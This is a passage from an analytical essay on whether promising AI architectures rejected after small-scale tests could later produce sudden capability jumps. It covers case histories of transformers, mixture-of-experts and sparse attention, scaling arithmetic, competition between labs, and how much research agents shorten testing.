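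Data from a longer period suggest something similar. Ho and colleagues used results from about 230 language models and found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every seven or eight months. The transformer reduced the compute needed roughly tenfold, which equals nearly two years of that progress. Over the same period, the compute used in large training runs doubled about every six months. Together, the two trends produced about twelvefold growth a year, so the transformer's gain equaled about eleven months of combined growth.

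A gain of that size would be noticeable if it had arrived all at once, but the data contain no clear break. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of a given year, and found a pronounced difference for 2017 but only small differences for every other year they tried. A lasting speed-up from the transformer should also have been visible when they tested 2018. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a modest one.

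Growth in compute probably spread the transformer's effect over several years. In a rough breakdown, the same team attributes about 83% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to the increase in parameters. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, used about 14,000 times as much compute as the large translation model. The transformer made that compute more useful, but OpenAI still had to scale up to it over successive models.

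### The engineering behind mixture-of-experts

Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a layer for large language models, with a small gating network that chooses the experts. With computation per token held fixed, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) than ordinary models. With an equal number of passes through the training text, it also slightly beat the best published result while using 6% as much computation per token.

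The saving was smaller in practice. That model trained for 15 hours on 16 chips, while the previous record holder had needed 59 hours on 32. The new model therefore used about an eighth of the chip time instead of a seventeenth, partly because each of its chips did about a third less arithmetic per second than the previous record holder's.

Chips work efficiently only when they process many tokens with the same parameters. If the gate sends each token to 4 of 4,096 experts, a batch of 1,000 tokens gives each expert about one token, and the chip spends most of its time loading parameters. Shazeer and colleagues pooled tokens from many chips so that each expert had more to process at once. But the tokens then had to travel between chips, and a cluster can do arithmetic thousands of times faster than it can move data across its network.

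Four years later, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) wrote in *Switch Transformers* that complexity, communication overhead and unstable training were still slowing the design's adoption. They simplified the gating, made pre-training up to seven times faster with the same computing resources, and trained models with up to a trillion parameters.

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, identified uncertain quality during fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks) as another obstacle. This is closer to the kind of doubt that would support the gradual view, because a lab could see a good result in pre-training without knowing whether the advantage would last through fine-tuning. The team addressed the problem with a mixture-of-experts model of 269 billion parameters that needed about as much computation as an ordinary model of 32 billion. It was the first mixture-of-experts model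 to set records across a wide range of fine-tuned tasks.

### A forecast that experts would stop helping

In the same month, researchers at DeepMind published a discouraging forecast. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with three methods of assigning tokens to experts. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

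log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters that each token uses, and E the number of experts. Both b and the exponent a are negative, so more parameters or more experts lower the loss. But c is positive, so extra experts help less as N grows. The published coefficients for the best method imply these benefits from 64 experts:

| Parameters used per token | Size of the ordinary model with equal loss |
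|---|---|
| 15 million | About 6 times as large |
| 1.3 billion | About 3 times as large |
| 100 billion | About 1.5 times as large |

The law predicted that experts would stop helping at 937 billion parameters with the best method, and at about 85 billion with the other two. The team recommended using experts in any model with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Two years later, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). They argued that the forecast depended on training every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size, and making each expert as large as the layer it replaced. When they varied both, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with scale. An ordinary transformer would need 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and more than 40 times as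 much at 10²⁵.

Their forecast was also a long extrapolation. By the standard rule, their largest runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, so the fortyfold figure lies more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Later results at least support the forecast's direction. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites work above 50 billion parameters in which mixture-of-experts models matched or beat ordinary ones with similar or less computation per token.

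The DeepMind forecast is the clearest published case of small experiments understating a design's value at full scale. There is no public record that it made labs wait, however, and without that it is not good evidence for the gradual view. Clark and colleagues hoped their results would speed up adoption, and the size limit they forecast for the best method was larger than any ordinary language model a lab had announced. The repeated complaints about communication and instability explain more of the delay.

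The design also changed while labs were waiting. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) credits DeepSeek's 2024 version with showing the benefit of many small experts alongside a few that every token uses. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, brought mixture-of-experts into a leading open model in December 2023. By February 2025, combining mixture-of-experts with a memory-saving form of attention was common practice in leading models, according to *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Closed labs may have adopted mixture-of-experts earlier. Ho and colleagues mention a rumor that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a mixture-of-experts model.

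### The vision transformer

A Google team published the vision transformer in October 2020. It cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. The team first trained it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images. It scored a few percentage points below similarly sized convolutional networks, which were then the standard design for images. When the team trained it on about 300 million images from an in-house collection, it slightly outperformed the best convolutional networks and needed less compute to train.

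Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images that are useful, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn these regularities, which takes a lot of data. With enough data, the built-in assumptions matter less and can become a limitation.

This is the clearest false negative of the four histories, because a lab that tested only on ImageNet would have had good reason to drop the design. The test used too little data, but its models were not necessarily too small. The training recipe also caused part of the deficit. In December 2020, Facebook researchers got competitive results from ImageNet alone, largely by training on many altered copies of its images.

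The Vision Transformer's disappointing result on ImageNet caused almost no delay after publication, because the same paper included the successful large-scale result. Three months later, OpenAI used the design in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Poor results on ImageNet may have caused some delay before publication. Three years passed between the original transformer and its success with images, and anyone who tried the idea on ImageNet in that time could have seen a poor result and moved on without publishing it.

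### Sparse attention at DeepSeek

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting a transformer's attention to nearby tokens when texts are very long, and planned to investigate the idea. Researchers produced many versions of sparse attention over the next eight years, but most leading open models kept full attention.

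Yuan and colleagues, who worked mainly at DeepSeek, gave two reasons. One was that doing less arithmetic often didn't save time. In modern models, several attention heads share the same stored information about earlier tokens. If each head selects different tokens, the chip has to load everything any of them selected, so it moves nearly as much data as with full attention. The other was that most methods made a model sparse only after it had trained with full attention, which could damage abilities it had learned. Even in 2026, *Inference Time Context Sparsity* described poor fit with hardware as a common argument against sparsity.

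The team's own design, Native Sparse Attention, divides the text into blocks. Each token attends to compressed summaries of the blocks, then to the full content of the few most relevant ones and a window of recent tokens. In a model with 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, it averaged 0.456 on nine benchmarks, against 0.443 for full attention. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, it ran up to nine times as fast as full attention in the forward pass and six times as fast when computing gradients.

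DeepSeek put a different version into V3.2-Exp seven months later. A small extra network, the indexer, scores all the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is about one in 64 at the end of a 128,000-token text. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company started from an existing model, trained the indexer to imitate that model's full attention, and then trained the whole model on about 944 billion more tokens. The result performed about as well as its predecessor and was much cheaper to run on long texts.

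The switch to an indexer is surprising given the February work. Yuan and colleagues had warned that selecting individual tokens uses chips poorly. They had also tried training a selector with a separate loss in a 3-billion-parameter model, and it did worse than their own design. V3.2-Exp nevertheless selects individual tokens and trains its selector with a separate loss. The results are compatible, because the small experiment selected whole blocks and did not start from an already trained model. But a lab that rejected all such selectors because of the small test would have missed the version that DeepSeek adopted.

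The Chinese company Zhipu adopted the same attention mechanism five months after V3.2-Exp, in a model with 744 billion parameters. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a preliminary test on a smaller model, in which the score on texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 79.2 to 71.4 after Zhipu had trained only the indexer. Training the whole model on another 150 billion tokens brought the score to within 0.35 points of the original. If Zhipu had stopped after the first stage, the test would have wrongly shown that the mechanism caused a large loss in performance.

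The main stage of converting the large model took only 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 28.5 trillion used to train the base model. The new attention scored higher on one long-text question-answering test (86.0 against 79.7) and lower on another (63.0 against 66.3). A lab can therefore test this kind of design at full scale with very little extra training, which removes much of the need to rely on small models, though few architectural changes are so easy to add to a finished model.

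DeepSeek developed sparse attention further in V4, which was public by late April 2026. The larger version of V4 needs only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 on texts of a million tokens. DeepSeek's own comparison in *DeepSeek-V4* places the model about three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning, so the design did not give the company a sudden lead. By November 2026, *LeanSparse* (2026) treated models with built-in sparse attention as an established class.

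Most of the wait since 2017 seems to have been because sparse attention was hard to make fast and trainable, and DeepSeek spent part of the seven months developing a new version. Doubt about test results contributed more clearly to MiniMax's return to full attention.

### Reasoning training spread faster

Reasoning training was a change of method that labs could adopt without a new architecture. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. DeepSeek later called these models a pivotal moment that substantially improved performance in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics.

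These dates do not prove that rivals took only three to five months to recognize the method. Some had probably begun their own work before o1 appeared, and OpenAI had developed the method privately for an unknown time. But small tests can't have delayed the rivals for long after September 2024, because o1 had convincingly demonstrated the method at large scale.

Yuan and colleagues wanted to test whether their 27-billion-parameter models could learn long mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training used for models like R1, had limited effect on smaller models, so they trained theirs on solutions from R1 instead. Reasoning training is therefore a better example of a method that brought a fairly abrupt rise than any of the four architectures.

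### Designs that left no record

Doubtful test results explain little of the delay in these histories, though mixture-of-experts is a partial exception. This is weak evidence about how often small tests fail to show a real advance, because the comparison includes only designs that eventually succeeded. A design that nobody revived would have no adoption history to compare.

A simple example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose that labs recognize half of all real advances quickly from small tests and miss the rest, and that each year somebody revives 5% of those still missed. After eight years, about a third of the missed advances will have been recognized. For every 100 advances, historians would then know of 50 that labs recognized quickly and 17 that they recognized late, while 33 would still be unknown. Only a quarter of the known advances would look delayed, although small tests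 had missed half of all advances.

The record also cannot include delays longer than the period it covers. Modern language-model research is young, so a 2018 design that will take 15 years to be recognized still looks like a failure. Counting from 1991, it took 26 years to develop a version of mixtures of experts that worked well in large language models, although for most of that time researchers lacked the chips and data to make good use of the method.

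A lab could estimate how much it has missed by testing a random sample of its rejected designs at a much larger scale. The Tencent retest did something similar over a very small range and found only modest gains. No lab appears to have published an experiment that shows how many rejected designs would produce a large gain in a model a hundred times bigger.

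## Whether a delay makes the eventual jump smaller or larger

If some good designs do go unused for years, the delay alone makes the jump later but not smaller or larger. Its size depends on what else changes before a lab adopts the design.

Take a design with a compute-equivalent gain of ten at every scale. When a lab switches to it, the lab's largest model improves as much as if its training compute had grown tenfold. If G is the gain and g is the factor by which training compute normally grows in a year, the jump equals this many years of normal growth:

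log G / log g

At the fivefold annual growth in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a tenfold gain is worth 1.4 years of progress whenever a lab adopts the architecture. A lab that waits three years has worse models than it could have had during those years, but then ends up where it would have been if it had switched at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review from early 2018, also measures jumps by the years of past progress that would have brought the same improvement.

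A delay makes the eventual jump smaller when the jump is measured in loss. With the exponent of −0.15 used earlier, three more years of growth roughly halve the reduction in loss from a tenfold gain. But they also roughly halve the reduction from a normal year of growth, so the jump stands out from the trend just as clearly.

### How fast the trend itself is moving

A given gain equals more years of progress when the trend is slower. Training compute has grown faster than most of what supports it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, gives the growth of the two companies' spending, and the dashboard gives the growth of chip sales.

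| What is growing | Growth per year | Years of growth equal to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 2.1 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 |

The first rate is itself uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, which corresponds to between 1.7 and 1.3 years.

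Training compute can't outgrow chip production forever. Epoch AI notes that once the top labs hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. Labs have also been increasing the length of training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects that to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and longer ones no longer make economic sense. If nothing replaces that factor, compute growth falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold gain equals 1.8 years of growth.

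Faster progress in software, by contrast, would make the jump stand out less. The estimate given at the start put software progress at roughly twentyfold a year, including ordinary improvements, so a tenfold gain was worth about nine months of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, a tenfold gain is worth less than five months. If METR's estimate is right and other labs are similar, a design adopted today would stand out less than the same design adopted two years ago.

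### Improvements to the old design

Engineers keep improving the architecture they already use, but this often leaves the gap between it and an unused rival unchanged. Cleaner data or a better optimizer may help both designs equally, in which case the new one is still ten times as efficient whenever somebody adopts it. The gap narrows only when an improvement helps the old design alone or gives it some of the new design's advantage.

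If such improvements make the old design 1.3 times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain shrinks to 7.7-fold after one year and 4.6-fold after three. After three years, the jump is worth 0.9 years instead of 1.4.

Nobody knows how quickly improvements that only transformers can use would erode a new architecture's advantage. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If all of that decline came from transformer-only improvements, a tenfold advantage would disappear in eleven months. Most of it probably came from other sources, such as cheaper chips and better training data, which would help other architectures too.

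A lab could use four sets of small runs to test whether a delay changes the size of the jump. It would train the old and new designs with the recipe from the year the new one appeared, and again with today's recipe. If today's recipe makes the old design four times as efficient and the new design only twice as efficient, the new design's advantage has halved. If both improve equally, its advantage is unchanged. The lab would need to tune each combination separately, since a recipe that engineers refined for years on transformers may at first work poorly for a neglected design.

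### Adopting the new design in parts

A lab can also adopt a design only partly at first, as Moonshot did with linear attention. Suppose a tenfold gain consists of four parts, each a factor of about 1.8, and the lab adds one at each of four half-yearly releases. Each part is equivalent to about four months of compute growth. Over the two years, the lab's models improve as if compute had grown 250-fold instead of 25-fold, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as usual throughout, with no single large step.

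Adopting the components separately spreads out the gain only if they are useful separately. To check, a lab can add each component alone to the old design and remove each one alone from the new design. If the components do nothing by themselves but bring a tenfold gain together, the lab has to adopt them all at once. If one component brings nearly the whole gain, as the learned mixing did in DeepSeek's test of hyper-connections, nearly all of the gain still arrives in one step.

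Caution can also combine gains that would otherwise have arrived separately, because each big training run can include every improvement that has passed its tests since the last run. Three unrelated improvements that each double efficiency are worth about five months of progress apiece. If slow testing delays all three until the same run, they arrive together as an eightfold gain, worth 1.3 years.

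### Releasing models along the way

The public would see a smaller jump if the lab released models at several sizes on the way up. With a tenfold gain, a model trained on a tenth of the usual compute matches the best existing model. A model trained on about a third of the usual compute is 3.2 times ahead in equivalent compute, and a full-scale model is ten times ahead. Customers would first notice a familiar level of ability at a much lower price, and would then see two steps, each equal to about eight and a half months of usual progress.

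Epoch AI argues that investors facing uncertain returns will prefer to expand compute perhaps tenfold at a time and check the results, since a failed thousandfold expansion would waste an enormous sum. It also notes that growing in steps lets a lab learn how well an algorithm scales before committing to a much larger run. Both reasons are weaker for a lab that already has the chips. It can run the intermediate tests privately, and releasing the models would alert its rivals.

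The evidence for this condition would be a public series of models with the same new design and disclosed training compute, released far enough apart for outsiders to react. DeepSeek came fairly close with sparse attention, which it released in an experimental model seven months before V4. Most leading labs disclose neither architecture nor compute, so outsiders have to look for jumps in benchmark scores.

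Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, whose highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at that rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the rise notable and say the score is higher than the trend for reasoning models would have predicted, but they add that it is only one data point. A tenfold gain adopted all at once would need to produce a clearer break than this, unless everything else was also improving fast at the time.

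### When the gain grows during the wait

Delay makes the jump larger if the new design's advantage grows with compute. Suppose that the gain grows as compute to the power 0.25, as in the earlier example of a design that fails its small tests. With fivefold growth a year, compute rises 125-fold in three years, and the gain rises by a factor of

125^0.25 ≈ 3.3

A design that could match today's best old model with 1/10 of its compute could match the best old model of three years from now with 1/33 of that model's compute, so the design's advantage would grow by a factor of 3.3. The factor would be 2.8 if compute grew only fourfold a year, and 3.8 if it grew sixfold.

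The jump grows even more if the lab spends its whole budget on the new design, because the design then reaches a higher level of performance, where its advantage is larger. The old design would need 22 times as much compute to match the new one today, and 108 times as much after three years. Each year of waiting adds four months of compute growth to the jump. This table compares the jump in the three cases, in years of compute growth.

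| Delay | Constant tenfold gain | Old design gains 1.3× a year on the new one | Gain grows as C^0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 years | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Both effects can operate at once. With these numbers, they cancel if improvements that help only the old design make it about 1.7 times as efficient each year. If those improvements are faster, the jump shrinks even though the gain grows.

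The exponent of 0.25 is close to the transformer's 0.28 against LSTMs, and the transformer was an exceptional case. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a milder example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts layers multiply efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.11, and a three-year delay would multiply the gain by only 1.7.

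Davidson also guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. He is concerned with whether scale-dependent gains distort estimates of an intelligence explosion, but regularly retesting rejected designs would also limit how far a missed advance could grow. At an exponent of 0.25, a gain takes almost six years to rise from 1 to 10, so a lab that retested every year at full scale would catch it while it was still below 1.5.

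Retesting every rejected design at full scale is far too expensive, and smaller tests reveal an improvement later. In a test at a hundredth of full-scale compute, the new design ties with the old one when its gain at full scale is already 3.2. At a ten-thousandth, it ties when that gain is already ten. So the largest hidden jumps come from labs that never retest old ideas or always retest them on very small models.

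A longer delay also means more chips are available to run the finished model. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises almost sixteenfold in three years. AI Impacts argues that the ease of copying software cannot cause a jump by itself, because each copy normally replaces a program that was only slightly worse. But it can amplify a jump that has another cause, such as a much better architecture.

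### What the lab sees and what the public sees

Testing a design at increasing scales splits a jump into smaller surprises for the people who see the results. Suppose a lab tests the constant tenfold design at a hundredth and then a tenth of full-scale compute. After the first test, its researchers know that something unusual has happened. After the second, they have a model that matches their best one with a tenth of the training compute, and the full-scale run may still be months away. Outsiders who don't know about the tests see the normal trend until the release, and then the whole gain at once.

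Testing an architecture at more intermediate scales gives only the lab more warning, unless it discloses the results. The jump the public sees can therefore be larger than the one the lab sees. For example, if a lab trains two successive models and releases only the second, its staff see the improvement in two steps, while everyone else sees it in one.

A recent dispute about the pace of research at Anthropic shows how far public and private accounts can differ. The company's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's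 Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of that judgement in November.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The same reason would plainly apply to the details of a much better architecture. Outsiders could still get a useful warning from the size of the gain and the amount of compute at which the lab measured it, and neither number would reveal how the design works.

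Even inside the lab, the ladder helps only if someone acts on the results. The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* asks developers to monitor how quickly a model improves during training, stop and audit it if it improves unusually fast, and take special care when scaling up new architectures. This advice is harder to follow when a design's advantage grows with compute, because each test understates the advantage at the next scale.

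### How rare large jumps are

There is a much older dispute about discontinuous progress, or sudden departures from a past trend, and whether to expect a large jump from a new design is part of it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress were rare across technologies. It had verified about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It then looked for reasons to think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would be an exception. It found none convincing but considered the question open.

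Several of those reasons apply to a new architecture. One is that intelligence may rest on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it would make most of the progress in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare, so the argument needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple discoveries tend to cause jumps.

A new kind of technology may also start at a high level on a measure that nobody could improve before. The counterargument is that important measures are nearly always preceded by a broader measure that people could already improve. For example, an AI with a new trait that transformed the economy would also change how well people can turn resources into profit, which older technologies have been improving all along.

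A third argument concerns hardware. AI Impacts points out that if adding hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it by the time they approach AGI, unless a new algorithm, for instance, suddenly creates an opportunity to use hardware well. A breakthrough architecture would be such an exception, so this reply doesn't count against the possibility of one.

AI Impacts also gives an economic reason to expect smooth progress in the things people value. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed a certain speed, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the cost would offset much of the benefit. Labs would likewise put great effort into an architecture if they expected a tenfold gain from it, but a design that failed its small-scale tests would give them no reason to expect one.

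The low base rate also offers only limited reassurance, because the review's count of very large jumps includes only those worth at least ten years of progress, a very high bar in a field that moves this fast. At fivefold growth a year, such a jump would require a nearly ten-million-fold compute-equivalent gain, so the count would leave out even a thousandfold gain. AI Impacts' own example of a discontinuity, a 2007 advance in computer chess, was worth a bit over five years.

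### Whether a new design would start out better

Those who expect gradual progress often argue that the first version of a new method is poor and overtakes the old method through many small improvements. Reasoning models partly fit this pattern. They were a major change of method, but on Epoch AI's index they appear mainly as faster improvement, about 14 points a year compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Mixture-of-experts layers, which took years of engineering, also fit the pattern.

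The reply is that the first version of a new design could use the data, software and chips that developers had built up for the old one, and perhaps parts of existing models. If today's models lack one crucial ability, a crude way of adding it might produce a system that already recalls facts far better than people and works much faster than they do. On this argument, a delay makes the jump larger because there is more to reuse each year. It is uncertain how much a new architecture could reuse, because it would usually have to relearn everything from scratch during pre-training.

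Tom Davidson and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned of sudden AI progress, have a more basic disagreement about whether forecasts of AI progress can rely on compute. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI abilities rise smoothly with compute, adjusted for better algorithms. The rise can still be very fast, and Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. MIRI objects that somebody might invent a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning at any level of compute, and that forecasts based on compute would then stop applying.

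MIRI's best-known evidence is that evolution produced many fairly similar apes and then a species that went to the moon. Critics respond that evolution was not selecting apes for engineering, so a large improvement in engineering was easy once it started. Labs, by contrast, deliberately train AI for the abilities they want. Davidson accepted that the argument from evolution made it somewhat more likely that a technique developed over a few months could improve AI by orders of magnitude. He thought the increase in likelihood should be small, because evolution is a single example and differs from research in important ways. According to the blog, his model describes progress within the current approach and largely assumes that no such technique appears.

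*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a related argument from differences between people. Einstein achieved far more than other leading physicists, although his brain had not had three times as much training. The post takes this as evidence that some architectures improve much faster than transformers in response to small changes. A commenter suggests instead that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so minor differences could make a few people much better at it. AI developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning, which would leave fewer such easy gains. Einstein's lead is therefore weak evidence about what a new neural network could do.

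The transformer is a better precedent, and it suggests a jump of moderate size. At today's rate of compute growth, the tenfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated would equal 1.4 years of growth, and the 77-fold gain that the MIT team extrapolated would equal 2.7 years. Developers took years to scale transformers up, which spread out the gain, but a lab that found a comparable design today could reach full scale much sooner with the clusters it already has.

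## Whether rival labs and AI research agents shorten the delay

The best available model improves as soon as one lab adopts a better design, so the delay before a capability jump depends on the quickest lab. If one lab drops a good design after a misleading small test, a rival may still pick it up. AI agents that write code and run experiments with little supervision could also let every lab test more ideas and test them sooner.

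### Five labs and one idea

Suppose five labs each test the same real advance on small models, and each has a 50% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If their errors are identical, the chance is 50%, the same as with one lab.

Real labs fall somewhere in between. One way to model this is to assume that a share s of real advances fails every lab's test for the same reason, and that the labs miss the others independently, each with probability q. The chance that n labs all miss an advance is then

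s + (1 − s)qⁿ

In this table, q is set so that a single lab always misses half of all real advances.

| Number of labs | No shared failures | 10% fail everywhere | 20% fail everywhere | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 31% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% | 21% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

If 20% of advances fail small-scale tests at every lab, five labs will recognize about as many advances as ten. A sixth lab helps only if it tests differently, for example on larger models.

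The calculation also assumes that every lab tries the idea. If each lab has only a 40% chance of trying a published design, and misses its value half the time when it does, all five will overlook it 33% of the time, even if their errors are independent. If the inventors keep the idea secret, only their own lab will test it.

Rivals can also shorten the wait for designs that some lab would eventually recognize. Suppose five independent labs would each take a year on average to recognize a design, with the same chance of success every month. The first to recognize it would then take about 2.4 months on average.

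### What makes labs' errors alike

Testing at small scale is probably the most important cause of error that labs share, because a design that outperforms the transformer only in large models will fail every lab's small tests.

Labs that share benchmarks can also miss the same problems. The standard benchmarks did not reveal the weakness in MiniMax's hybrid, so another lab would probably have missed it too. Labs copy one another's recipes as well, and any that followed OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data would have shared its error. Hardware can hold back a design at every lab, as it did with early sparse attention.

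Labs with different setups are less likely to make the same errors. Attention residuals did very badly in Tencent's dense model but well in Moonshot's mixture-of-experts model. MiniMax went back to full attention, while Moonshot released a hybrid. Google trains its models on chips it designs, so an architecture that runs slowly on Nvidia's chips might have a better chance at Google.

Competition therefore protects well against a bad reimplementation or an unsuitable recipe, because another lab is unlikely to make the same mistake. It helps much less when a design needs scale, unless at least one lab is willing to test it at a larger size than the others.

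### Startups that bet on something else

A new company does most to shorten the delay if it tests approaches the large labs have set aside. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026 and started Core Automation. The Information reported that month that he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion to build models that keep learning from experience and need far less data, possibly with an architecture other than the transformer. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns mainly by trial and error, which is a bet more on a training method than on an architecture.

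At launch, each company had a research plan but had published no comparison with a transformer at any scale, so larger labs had nothing to adopt yet.

Budgets of that size would pay for serious tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI systems' research judgement, prices an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip at $2.50. At that price and the speed of the Tencent runs, the costs are roughly as follows.

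| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| As large as MiniMax's sparse-attention test | 10²³ | $190,000 |
| A hundredth of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| A tenth of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁵ | $100 million |

A startup with $500 million could afford several runs at a hundredth of Grok 4's scale, although it would also need good engineers and a large cluster. If one of those runs showed a tenfold gain, larger labs would have strong reasons to copy the design or buy the company. But a startup has reason to believe in its own design and show investors its best results, so a rival would be right to rerun the comparison before changing its plans.

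### Which steps agents can speed up

The best data on agents inside a lab come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may reflect better choices by the researchers.

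AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is running a finished model for users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real research is much messier than benchmarks. Its comparison implies that agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolating from benchmark scores gave nearly 27 hours.

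An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if someone can check its output quickly and try again. Checking is harder in an architecture test, because a subtle bug can produce the same poor results as a bad design.

To estimate how much time agents could save, this example uses the middle of each range in the rough test-ladder schedule given earlier. It assumes that the lab starts a main run every four months. It also assumes that agents write code five times as fast as people and shorten the tuning and the final checks, but can't shorten the larger training runs.

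| Step | Weeks without agents | Weeks with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build the design into the lab's code | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Tune small models and fit scaling laws | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Check the prediction at larger sizes | 3 | 3 |
| Test stability, tasks and post-training | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait for the next main run | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Total | 18 | 14.25 |

AI research agents cut testing time by about 40% but the whole delay by only about 20%, because most of the remaining time is spent on large runs and waiting for a slot.

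They would matter much more for a design that needs six months of engineering. Under the same assumptions, its total delay would fall from about 41 weeks to 19. Engineering was also the main obstacle for mixture-of-experts layers and sparse attention, so agents may save the most time there. But making a new kind of attention run fast is probably closer to the inference coding that agents usually failed at than to the monitoring they did well.

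Agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. The Rundown AI reports that people interviewed at OpenAI credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's agent, Codex, helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgement.

### How well agents choose experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure that judgement separately from coding skill. In their benchmark, one model acts as the researcher, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. The eight tasks include choosing training data, pre-training language models and fine-tuning. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100. The team also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and limits. They used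 the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

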